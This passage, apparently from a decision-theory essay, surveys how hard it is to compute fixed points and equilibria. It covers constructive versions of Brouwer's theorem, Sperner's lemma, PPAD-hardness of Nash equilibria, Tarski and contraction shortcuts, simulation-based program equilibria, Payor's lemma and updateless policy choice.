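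Brattka, Le Roux and colleagues (2012), in *Connected Choice and the Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem*, ask whether a method for solving one of these problems, used once, is enough to solve the other. Let A be the set of numbers that represent infinite paths of a given tree. The points (x, y) with at least one coordinate in A form a connected set, and Baigger's construction in effect yields a map whose fixed points all lie in that set. Every fixed point therefore has a coordinate that represents a path, but a program may be unable to tell which coordinate it is.

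A third dimension can supply this information. Brattka and colleagues use the points (x, y, z) where x is in A if z = 0, y is in A if z = 1, and both are in A if z is in between. This set is connected too. The program can use x if an approximation shows that z is below 2/3, and y if it shows that z is above 1/3. The two-dimensional case needs a much more elaborate construction, but the result is the same. From dimension two upwards, finding a fixed point is exactly as hard as finding a path. In dimension one, it is as hard as the intermediate value theorem, which is strictly easier.

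Making the map smoother does not always make a fixed point easier to find. Suppose f multiplies the distance between any two points by at most L. If L is below 1, applying f repeatedly converges to its only fixed point. Brattka and colleagues show that if L is above 1, even at 1.01, finding a fixed point is as hard as it is for continuous maps in general. To see why, take a map f with L = 9. The map that moves each point x only a thousandth of the way to f(x) has the same fixed points, but its L is at most 1.01. A deliberating agent that takes smaller steps therefore does not make its equilibria easier to find in this sense.

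Without excluded middle, the equivalence between Brouwer's theorem and weak König's lemma needs a new proof. Earlier constructive work relied on the lesser limited principle of omniscience (LLPO), which says that if an infinite 0–1 string contains at most one 1, then either all its even positions or all its odd positions contain 0. We can use LLPO to choose a branch at a fork in an infinite tree. At least one of the two branches goes on forever, so we can build a string of 0s with a 1 in an even position if the left branch dies out first, or in an odd position if the right branch does. LLPO then gives us a branch that never dies out first, which must be infinite. *Constructive Reverse Mathematics* (Diener, 2018) explains that a whole path requires infinitely many such choices, so the argument also uses the axiom of countable choice.

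*Constructive equivalence between Brouwer's fixed-point theorem and weak König's lemma* (Kawai, 2026) proves the equivalence in a system without excluded middle or the full axiom of countable choice. In that system, LLPO alone is too weak to prove Brouwer's theorem. If it were enough, RCA₀ would also prove the theorem, because RCA₀ has excluded middle and so proves LLPO. RCA₀ would then prove weak König's lemma, which it does not. Kawai generalises Orevkov's construction to turn any infinite tree into a uniformly continuous map of the square whose fixed points give information about the tree's infinite paths.

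A computable map always has a limit-computable fixed point, even if it has no computable one. Potgieter shows how to turn a map into a tree by dividing the square into ever smaller squares and dropping each one once a calculation shows that the map moves every point in it. An infinite path through the remaining squares converges to a fixed point. A program can guess the leftmost surviving branch of each length, and every digit of its guess eventually settles. These fixed points are therefore no harder to compute than some reflective oracles. The usual textbook proof instead takes a sequence of nearly fixed points and a point around which they cluster. Such a point can be harder to compute, because some computable sequences in [0, 1] have no limit-computable cluster point. *Computability and Analysis, a Historical Approach* (2016) credits this 2008 result to Le Roux and Ziegler.

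### Sperner's lemma and nearly fixed points

An approximate version of Brouwer's theorem has a constructive proof. For any tolerance, a uniformly continuous map moves some point by less than that tolerance. The proof uses Sperner's lemma, a result about labels on a triangle divided into smaller triangles.

Suppose an agent predicts its own move in rock-paper-scissors and plays the move that beats it. If it believes it will play rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s, it actually plays them with probabilities

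f(r, p, s) = (s, r, p).

The possible beliefs form a triangle, with certainty about one move at each corner. Joining the midpoints of the sides cuts it into four smaller triangles. Each vertex is labeled with a move whose probability f lowers. Such a move exists unless f leaves the vertex fixed, because the probabilities sum to 1 before and after.

| Belief (r, p, s) | Response | Label |
|---|---|---|
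| (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | Rock |
| (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | Paper |
| (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0) | Scissors |
| (1/2, 1/2, 0) | (0, 1/2, 1/2) | Rock |
| (0, 1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 0, 1/2) | Paper |
| (1/2, 0, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | Scissors |

The last three vertices form the middle triangle, which has all three labels. It also contains the fixed point (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

Sperner's lemma states that some small triangle always has all three labels, as long as no vertex on a side has the label of the opposite corner. This condition holds for any map, because f cannot lower a probability that is already 0. To prove the lemma, call a small edge a door if its ends have the labels rock and paper:

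1. The side from the rock corner to the paper corner has only these two labels. They start with rock and end with paper, so they change an odd number of times, and the side has an odd number of doors. The other two sides have none.
2. Enter the triangle through one of these outer doors. If the third label of the small triangle is rock or paper, it has exactly one other door, so go through that. If the third label is scissors, stop, because this triangle has all three labels.
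3. The walk never returns to a triangle it has visited, so it either stops inside or leaves through another outer door. Walks that leave pair up the outer doors, and an odd number of doors cannot all be in pairs. So at least one walk stops inside.

If the triangles are small enough, every corner of a triangle with all three labels is nearly fixed. Suppose that between any two corners of such a triangle, each probability differs by at most 0.001 in the beliefs and by at most 0.004 in the responses. At the corner labelled rock, f lowers the probability of rock. It can raise paper there by at most 0.001 + 0.004 = 0.005, because it lowers paper at the corner labelled paper. The same limit holds for scissors. The three changes sum to 0, so f lowers rock by at most 0.01.

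A program can't always determine whether f lowers a probability or leaves it unchanged. Kawai avoids exact comparisons by checking whether f moves a vertex by more than some small amount or by less than twice that amount. At least one of these always holds, and a finite calculation can confirm one that does. If the check finds a vertex that moves by less than the larger amount, that vertex is the nearly fixed point. Otherwise, f lowers some probability at every vertex by enough for the program to detect.

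A nearly fixed point may be far from every fixed point. The map f(x) = x + 0.001(0.9 − x) never moves a belief by more than 0.0009, but its only fixed point is 0.9. A discrepancy that small may not matter for a single decision, but if an agent starts with a belief of 0 and applies f repeatedly, its belief will be halfway to 0.9 after about 700 steps. To know that a nearly fixed point is close to a real one, the agent would need to know how far f moves points that are not close to any fixed point.

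Kawai gets from approximate fixed points to an exact one with the principle that a uniformly continuous function on a compact space attains its minimum. This principle is equivalent to weak König's lemma. Applied to the distance between x and f(x), it gives a point where that distance is 0. *Kakutani's fixed point theorem in constructive mathematics* (2016) likewise constructs approximate solutions for a class of set-valued maps and needs a principle equivalent to weak König's lemma only to make them exact.

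Diener observes that theorems equivalent to weak König's lemma often become constructive if we assume at most one solution. *Brouwer's fixed point theorem with sequentially at most one fixed point* (2011) gives a constructive proof under a strong form of uniqueness: any two sequences of points that come ever closer to being fixed must also approach each other. The approximations then converge to a fixed point without a further principle such as weak König's lemma.

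### Universes in which the exact theorem holds

Additional axioms can restore the exact theorem without assuming excluded middle for every statement. Shulman (2015), in *Brouwer's fixed-point theorem in real-cohesive homotopy type theory*, works in a setting where every collection has a topology and functions are continuous. Excluded middle cannot hold for all statements there, because a continuous function cannot separate the positive numbers from the rest of the number line. Shulman assumes it only for "crisp" statements, which do not depend on anything that varies continuously. Another axiom, real-cohesion, roughly means that a collection is discrete exactly when every map from the number line into it is constant. With these axioms he proves the exact form of Brouwer's theorem for a disc, but only for crisp functions, so the result does not give a fixed point that varies continuously with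 the function.

Cherubini, Coquand and colleagues (2024) remove this restriction in *A Foundation for Synthetic Stone Duality*, which uses four axioms. The main one concerns Boolean algebras, which can be thought of as systems of yes-or-no questions. Each algebra has a space of all consistent ways to answer its questions, and under the axiom every yes-or-no function on that space corresponds to exactly one question in the algebra. A second axiom gives the condition for a map between these spaces to reach every point, and the other two are limited forms of the axiom of choice.

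The axioms allow a proof of Brouwer's theorem by contradiction, even though excluded middle fails. If f moved every point of the disc, we could map each point x to the rim by following the line from f(x) through x. This map would leave every point of the rim in place. No such map exists, because a loop around the rim can shrink to a point within the disc but not within the rim.

LLPO explains why only one of these settings has the unrestricted theorem. Cherubini and colleagues derive LLPO from their axioms. Shulman proves that a version of it, that every real number is at least 0 or at most 0, is false in his setting. The unrestricted theorem would imply this version even in one dimension, by the argument from the topos with countable reals, so he could not have proved the theorem for all functions. As Cherubini and colleagues note, LLPO is not effectively valid, so their theorem does not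 provide an ordinary program for finding fixed points.

### How long the search takes

Sperner's walk always finds a nearly fixed point if it is started from enough doors, but it can take a very long time. With 1,000 segments on each side, the triangle contains a million small triangles, and each further decimal place multiplies this number by 100. In one dimension, ten halvings of the interval give three more decimal places. In 1989 Michael Hirsch, Christos Papadimitriou and Stephen Vavasis proved that for general maps, any method that only evaluates f at chosen points can need exponentially many steps in both the number of digits and the number of variables.

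A method that can read the program for f might find a shortcut. The complexity class PPAD, which Papadimitriou defined in 1994 to capture searches like Sperner's walk, helps researchers study this possibility. In such a search, an enormous set of points is arranged in lines, and a short program computes the next and previous point, if any, for each one. Given one end of a line, the task is to find any other end, whether of that line or another. Another end must exist because no finite line has only one. A problem is in PPAD if it can be efficiently converted into a search of this kind, and it is PPAD-complete if every problem in PPAD can also be efficiently converted into it. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for PPAD-complete problems or proved that none exists.

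Finding a nearly fixed point is PPAD-complete when the map is given as a program and the tolerance as a number of digits. Papadimitriou proved this in three dimensions, and Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng proved it in two. So the difficulty rises sharply from one dimension to two, as it does for exact fixed points.

In 2006 Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou showed that finding an approximate Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete for games with four players, and Chen and Deng soon proved that the problem is also hard for two. The four-player proof begins with games in which players do arithmetic with their mixing probabilities, much like the copying players in the finite existence proof for reflective oracles. Chen, Deng and Shang-Hua Teng also showed that two-player games stay hard even when the gain each player may still get by switching acts is as large as some fixed power of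 1/n, where n is the number of acts.

Finding an approximate equilibrium is easier when the allowance for error is fixed, for example at 1 per cent of the largest payoff. Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta proved in 2003 that some approximate equilibrium has each player mixing evenly over a short list of acts. The length of the list is proportional to log n, where n is the number of acts available to each player. A program can try all such lists in roughly n raised to a multiple of log n steps. Aviad Rubinstein showed in 2016 that, if PPAD-complete problems take exponential time, no method does much better for small enough allowances.

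### Equilibria that no fraction can express

Two-player games with rational payoffs always have an equilibrium in which all the probabilities are rational. Once we know which acts each player uses, requiring those acts to be equally good gives a set of linear equations. With three players, the equations contain products of probabilities, and John Nash gave an example in 1951 with irrational solutions.

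A small game shows how this happens. Each player chooses 0 or 1, and they choose 1 with probabilities x, y and z. Choosing 0 always pays 0. The expected payoffs for choosing 1 are:

- First player: 1 − y − yz.
- Second player: z + xz − 1.
- Third player: x − y.

If x were greater than y, the third player would choose 1, the second would then choose 1 too, and y could not be less than x. If x were less than y, the third player would choose 0, the second would also choose 0, and y could not be greater than x. So x = y. If both were 0, the first player would choose 1. If both were 1, the first player would stay with 1 only if z = 0, but the second would then choose 0. The first two players must therefore mix, so both their payoffs for choosing 1 are 0. This gives z = 1/(1 + x) and

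x² + x − 1 = 0.

The only equilibrium is x = y = z = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618.

Reflective oracles can have irrational answer probabilities for the same reason. Suppose a machine queries the oracle twice about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 1/2, then outputs 0 if both answers are 1 and outputs 1 otherwise. If the oracle answers 1 with probability r, the machine outputs 1 with probability 1 − r². As with the contrary machine L, this probability must equal 1/2, so r is 1/√2.

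Kousha Etessami and Mihalis Yannakakis introduced the class FIXP in 2007 for exact solutions of this kind. It covers problems that reduce to finding a fixed point of a map built from addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, maximum and minimum. Finding an exact Nash equilibrium of a three-player game is FIXP-complete. They also studied approximations that must lie close to an actual equilibrium, rather than just leave each player little to gain by switching strategies. Approximating one probability in some equilibrium to within any constant below 1/2 is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots exceeds a given whole number. Nobody has shown that this question is even in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check.

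### Agents that have to find the same solution

Every game with finitely many acts and rational payoffs has an equilibrium whose probabilities are algebraic numbers, which a program can approximate to any precision. Orevkov's obstacle therefore does not apply to these games, but only arises when agents must reason about arbitrary programs. The difficulty in finite games is time, which affects Skyrms's argument that agents should deliberate to equilibrium, because that argument assumes that deliberation uses no resources. Unless PPAD-complete problems are easier than most researchers expect, no rule whose steps are quick to compute can reach equilibrium in a reasonable number of steps in every game. An agent can act on an irrational probability if it can compute the probability's binary digits, by comparing them with tosses of a fair coin.

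FixDT requires more than finding a fixed point, since its agent must find the best one. Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel showed in 1989 that for two-player games, deciding whether some equilibrium gives a player at least a certain payoff is NP-complete. An agent may therefore be able to find one self-fulfilling belief without being able to tell whether a better one exists.

Several agents must also settle on the same fixed point. If Ann and Bob each run a search like Sperner's walk from different starting places on their coordination game, they may fail to coordinate, as they can when they use different oracles.

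The agents could agree in advance to use the same search with the same starting point. This would replace a shared oracle, but it makes the task harder because they now need one particular equilibrium. The standard search for two-player games is the Lemke–Howson algorithm. In 2011 Goldberg, Papadimitriou and Rahul Savani proved that finding the equilibrium it reaches is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Using a different equilibrium, even one an agent can find more quickly, would break the agreement.

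## Cases where simpler mathematics is enough

The hardness results for fixed points concern general maps and games, but many decision problems have extra structure that makes a solution easy to find. In other cases, a designer can build the agent or pose its question in a way that needs no topology. Each shortcut leaves out some agents or situations that Brouwer's and Kakutani's theorems cover.

### Two players with opposed interests

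In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 states that if each player has finitely many acts, there is an average payoff that the first player can guarantee and that the second can stop the first from exceeding. Von Neumann used a topological fixed-point argument, as Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler note in *Fixed Points in Epistemic Game Theory*, but the theorem can be proved with linear programming, which means finding the largest or smallest value of a linear expression whose variables must satisfy linear inequalities.

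Suppose the traveller again gets 10 for survival and pays 1 for the trip to Aleppo, but Death is now an opponent who wants her payoff to be as low as possible. If she goes to Aleppo with probability p, she expects 9p when Death is in Damascus and 10 − 11p when he is in Aleppo. She wants the largest v that satisfies

v ≤ 9p, v ≤ 10 − 11p, 0 ≤ p ≤ 1.

The first limit rises with p and the other falls, so the best p is where they meet, at p = 1/2 and v = 4.5. If Death goes to Aleppo with probability q, staying is worth 10q to her and leaving is worth 9 − 10q. Death's matching problem is to make the larger of these as small as possible, which he does by choosing q = 0.45, and this also gives 4.5. The duality theorem of linear programming states that the two values are always equal, which proves the minimax theorem. Known algorithms find the optimal probabilities in polynomial time.

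The players also don't have to settle on the same equilibrium. Any strategy that guarantees one player v forms an equilibrium with any opponent's strategy that limits her to v, so two agents can find such strategies through different searches and still be in equilibrium.

None of this extends to three players. Any two-player game becomes a three-player zero-sum game with the same equilibria if we add a bystander who makes no choices and whose payoff is minus the sum of the other two. Solving three-player zero-sum games is therefore at least as hard as solving two-player games in general. For the same reason, the simpler mathematics does not cover the many-player game that yields a reflective oracle for finitely many queries.

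### Monotone responses

A self-prediction map f is monotone if raising p never lowers f(p). Every monotone map from a complete lattice to itself has a lowest and a highest fixed point (Alfred Tarski's fixed-point theorem, published in 1955). A complete lattice is an ordered collection in which every set of members has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. Examples include the interval [0, 1] and the subsets of a given set, ordered by inclusion.

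The theorem does not require continuity. For [0, 1], let s be the least upper bound of all beliefs x with x ≤ f(x). Each such x satisfies x ≤ f(x) ≤ f(s), so s ≤ f(s). Applying f to both sides gives f(s) ≤ f(f(s)), which makes f(s) one of these beliefs, so f(s) ≤ s. Hence f(s) = s. The argument covers Demski's motor that runs exactly when the belief is above 3/4, with no need to fill in the jump.

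In a finite lattice, one can find the lowest fixed point by starting at the bottom and applying the map repeatedly. Suppose Eve will go to a party whatever happens, Finn will go if Eve does, and Gina and Hugo will each go if the other does. The map takes a predicted guest list to the list of people who would go if they believed it. Applied repeatedly from an empty list, the map gives Eve, then Eve and Finn, which is the lowest fixed point. The full list is also a fixed point, because everyone would go if they believed it. Gina and Hugo are in the same position as two FairBots, but the lowest fixed point leaves them both out, whereas the FairBots cooperate by Löb's theorem.

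On an infinite lattice, the iteration may have to continue past its limit to reach a fixed point. For example, on the interval [0, 1], let f(x) be x/2 + 1/4 when x is below 1/2, and 1 otherwise. Starting from 0, the iteration gives 1/4, 3/8, 7/16 and so on, approaching 1/2. This limit is not a fixed point, because f(1/2) = 1, but applying f once more reaches 1, which is a fixed point.

Monotonicity excludes every agent that avoids what it expects to do. For example, the likelier the traveller thinks she is to go to Aleppo, the less she wants to go. Applying a decreasing response twice gives an increasing one, but a fixed point of the doubled response may belong to a two-step cycle and not be a fixed point of the original. The contrary agent that must assign its act probability 0 or 1 moves from 0 to 1 and back to 0, and its prediction is wrong at both steps.

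Non-monotone maps also arise in epistemic game theory, which studies what players will do given what they believe about each other's acts and beliefs. Suppose act a pays Ann 1 whatever Bob does, while act b pays her 1 if Bob plays l and 0 if he plays r. Brandenburger and colleagues look for sets of acts that are consistent with both players being rational, believing each other rational, and so on. Given an act in the set, their map adds any other act that is just as good under every belief that could justify the first. If l is Bob's only permitted act, b always ties with a, so the map adds b. If r is permitted too, Ann can have a belief that justifies a alone, so the map does not add b. The larger input produces a smaller output, so Tarski's theorem doesn't apply.

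In a finite game, repeatedly deleting bad acts must end after finitely many rounds, so a fixed point still exists. If each round deletes the acts that some alternative beats whatever the opponent does, the final set contains every other consistent set. A stricter test also deletes an act if some alternative is never worse and sometimes better. Brandenburger and colleagues show that the sets consistent with this test need not all lie inside the final set, so repeated deletion finds one solution but can miss others entirely.

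### Contractions

A map is a contraction if it multiplies the distance between any two inputs by at most some constant c below 1. Repeated substitution then converges to the only fixed point, x*. It also comes with an error estimate, because

|x − x*| ≤ |x − f(x)| + |f(x) − f(x*)| ≤ |x − f(x)| + c|x − x*|,

and therefore

|x − x*| ≤ |x − f(x)| / (1 − c).

Suppose the map from beliefs to responses multiplies distances by at most c, where c is less than 1. If c is 1/2 and a belief differs from its response by 0.001, the fixed point is at most 0.002 away. A nearly fixed belief is therefore close to the fixed point, which Brouwer's theorem does not guarantee. The bound on the distance weakens as c approaches 1. For the map x + 0.001(0.9 − x), c is 0.999, and at x = 0 a discrepancy of 0.0009 shows only that the fixed point is within 0.9.

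Smaller steps can turn a decreasing response into a contraction. If the slope of f is always between −M and 0, an agent that moves only 1/(1 + M) of the way from x to f(x) follows a map whose slope is between 0 and M/(1 + M). Adjusting cautiously helps Skyrms's traveller in much the same way. Smaller steps don't help where the slope of f is above 1, because the slope of the new map is also above 1 there.

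### A program that simulates its opponent

Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) describes a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma that needs neither proofs nor an oracle. With a small probability ε, it cooperates outright. Otherwise it simulates how its opponent would play against it and copies that move. Oesterheld compares it to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

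Let p be the probability that the program cooperates with a copy of itself. Then

p = ε + (1 − ε)p,

so εp = ε and p = 1. The right-hand side is a contraction with c = 1 − ε. If ε were 0, every p would solve the equation, and the two programs would simulate each other forever.

When ε is positive, the simulation halts with probability 1. Each run has a chance ε of ending the chain, so the chance that the chain lasts more than n runs is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which tends to 0. With ε = 0.05, the average chain has 20 runs, and about 0.6 per cent of chains have more than 100. The last run in the chain cooperates, and every earlier run copies it.

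With the payoffs used for FairBot, defecting against this program yields 3 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 2ε. This is no more than the 2 from mutual cooperation as long as ε is at most 1/2. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses payoffs that reward mutual cooperation more, which raises the limit to 2/3. It also proves that the program cooperates with FairBot, and with PrudentBot once PrudentBot is changed slightly to allow for the program cooperating with DefectBot with probability ε.

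Simulation has the practical advantage of working on programs that are too opaque for anyone to prove much about. But Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, explain why it runs into trouble with three players. A program that simulates both of the others starts two new runs, each of which may start two more. The probability h that this ends satisfies

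h = ε + (1 − ε)h²,

which has the solutions 1 and ε/(1 − ε). The map is monotone, and applying it n times to 0 gives the probability of finishing within n levels, so h is the lower solution. With ε = 0.05, the programs halt only about one time in 19.

Simulating one opponent at random does not always solve this. If a program sees another defect in a simulation, it may be unable to tell whether that program defected first or was punishing a third program. Cooper and colleagues instead give all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program uses the position of the first number below ε to determine how many earlier rounds to simulate. It passes the sequence to the simulated programs with some initial entries removed, so they have fewer rounds to simulate and the process ends.

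Such programs can use this shared sequence to reach any achievable average payoffs that give each player more than the other players could limit it to. Without the sequence, they cannot reach every outcome available to programs that compare source code, and nobody has fully characterised which outcomes they can still reach.

### Payor's lemma

Proof-based cooperation has a shortcut of its own. James Payor found a lemma that does part of the work of Löb's theorem without an auxiliary self-referential sentence. It states:

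if PA ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then PA ⊢ x.

*Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* gives a proof in six steps, each of them a theorem of PA:

1. x → (□x → x). This is a tautology, since a true statement follows from anything.
2. □x → □(□x → x). PA proves step 1, so it proves that step 1 is provable, and provability carries over from the premise of a provable implication to its conclusion.
3. □(□x → x) → x. This is the assumption.
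4. □x → x, from steps 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x), because PA has proved step 4.
6. x, from steps 3 and 5.

Unlike the proof of Löb's theorem, this one needs neither the diagonal lemma nor the condition that □φ implies □□φ.

To get mutual cooperation, let E be the statement that both programs cooperate, and let each program cooperate exactly when PA proves □E → E. If PA proves this, both cooperate, so □(□E → E) implies E. PA can prove this implication from the programs' code, so by the lemma it proves E. Critch's *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (2023) extends the argument to three agents that may use different extensions of PA, and estimates that the proof takes about 6 lines instead of 18. Each program's code still mentions a statement about its own action, but the argument needs no further self-referential sentence.

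A version in Payor's *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* pairs a FairBot with a different program. Let A and B be the statements that each cooperates, with

A ↔ □(□A → B),

B ↔ □A.

Here A means that the other program cooperates, and B means that the FairBot cooperates. PA proves □A → B directly from the FairBot's code. The other program finds this proof and cooperates. PA can verify that it cooperates, so the FairBot finds a proof of A and cooperates too.

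The program with the condition for A is also safe against exploitation. If it cooperates, its search has succeeded, and PA can prove that it has. PA can therefore prove A, and so can also prove □A. Combined with □A → B, this gives a proof of B. If PA proves only truths, the opponent cooperates.

The lemma does not replace Löb's theorem for two ordinary FairBots. Their code yields □E → E, while the lemma requires □(□E → E) → E. The second follows from the first because □(□E → E) and □E are equivalent in PA, but that equivalence depends on Löb's theorem. Payor remarks that the core mechanism of his constructions echoes Löb's theorem.

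The shorter proof may still matter for agents that reason with probabilities. *Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025) notes that Löb's theorem has no direct analogue for such agents, because someone can be confident that her probability for x is accurate while thinking x unlikely. The post considers Payor's lemma a better candidate for generalisation, but does not yet derive a decision procedure for the probabilistic case.

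### Choosing a policy from outside

An agent can also avoid the self-prediction equation by choosing its whole policy as if from outside the situation. Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, selects the policy that looks best before the agent has observed anything. Yudkowsky and Soares propose something similar in functional decision theory, and say that their agents can adopt the best disposition without having committed to it beforehand.

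Suppose the traveller chooses the probability p of going to Aleppo, and Death, who can predict p but not her act, goes there with the same probability. They end up in different cities with probability 2p(1 − p), and she pays 1 whenever she travels, so her expected payoff is

20p(1 − p) − p = 19p − 20p².

A policy p is worth 19p − 20p². The slope is 19 − 40p, so the best policy is p = 0.475, which is worth 4.5125. Skyrms's deliberating traveller stops at p = 0.45, which is worth 4.5.

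To see why the answers differ, let Death go to Aleppo with a separate probability q. The traveller's payoff is then 9p + 10q − 20pq. Raising p with q fixed changes the payoff at the rate 9 − 20q, and the deliberating traveller stops where this is zero, at q = 0.45. But if q has to rise with p, the payoff also changes at the rate 10 − 20p, which is +1 at p = 0.45. She gains when Death is likelier to go to Aleppo because she is still more often in Damascus. A traveller who chooses from outside counts this gain and raises p to 0.475. If she then held q fixed at 0.475, Damascus would be worth 4.75 and Aleppo 4.25, so causal deliberation would lower p again.

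The zero-sum game gave a third answer, 1/2, because there Death picks his city to hurt her instead of copying her policy:

| Probability of going to Aleppo | Her payoff if Death uses the same probability | Her payoff if Death picks the worse city for her |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 4.5 | 4.05 |
| 0.475 | 4.5125 | 4.275 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Causal reasoning can also lead to 0.475 if the traveller is unsure whether she is real or Death's simulation of her. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies agents that give some credence to being a predictor's simulation of themselves. If the traveller is real, choosing Aleppo over Damascus gains her 9 − 20p. If she is the simulation, choosing Aleppo sends Death there, which gains the real traveller 10 − 20p. With equal credence in each, the acts tie when 19 − 40p = 0, so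 p = 0.475. Cooper and colleagues prove that if the predictor's response is smooth enough, the best policy is always among those a causal agent can accept under their methods. For some discontinuous responses, no reasonable assignment of such credences works in every case.

A single agent choosing its policy from outside needs only a maximum, not a fixed point. A continuous function on a closed, bounded set always has a maximum. Even when a bounded payoff jumps, some policy comes as close as desired to the best achievable value. Against the Death who reads p exactly and goes to the likelier city, the traveller's best response has no fixed point, but she still has a best policy, p = 1/2, worth 4.5. Approximation is also safer than with fixed points, since an agent whose policy is within 0.01 of the best value loses at most 0.01. In the traveller's problem with a Death who copies her policy,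 checking p at intervals of 0.001 guarantees about that accuracy. With many acts, the search can still take a very long time.

The method assumes that the agent knows how others' policies depend on its own. Cooper and colleagues call this the dependence function, and for the traveller it is q = p. An exact twin is equally easy to handle, since one choice determines both policies. But when the others are choosing too, the agent also has to work out the dependence function.

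In Ann and Bob's coordination game, Ann prefers the outcome (u, l) and Bob prefers (d, r). If Ann assumes that Bob will respond to her policy, she should commit to u, expecting him to play l and give her a payoff of 2. If Bob assumes that Ann will respond to his, he should commit to r, expecting her to play d. Both solve their maximisation problems correctly but get nothing, because their assumptions cannot both be true. Ann would face an ordinary maximisation problem if Bob's rule were settled before she chose, but if each policy must be best given the other, the pair has to be a fixed point of their combined responses.

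Letting the players choose programs instead of acts doesn't remove the difficulty. AlexMennen's *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* (2017) considers matching pennies between players who each submit a modal agent, such as FairBot, and may pick it at random. Any such random choice puts nearly all its probability on finitely many programs, and the other player can find a program that beats all of those and so wins almost every time. Either player can do this to the other, so this zero-sum game has no equilibrium. The minimax theorem does not apply because there are infinitely many programs.
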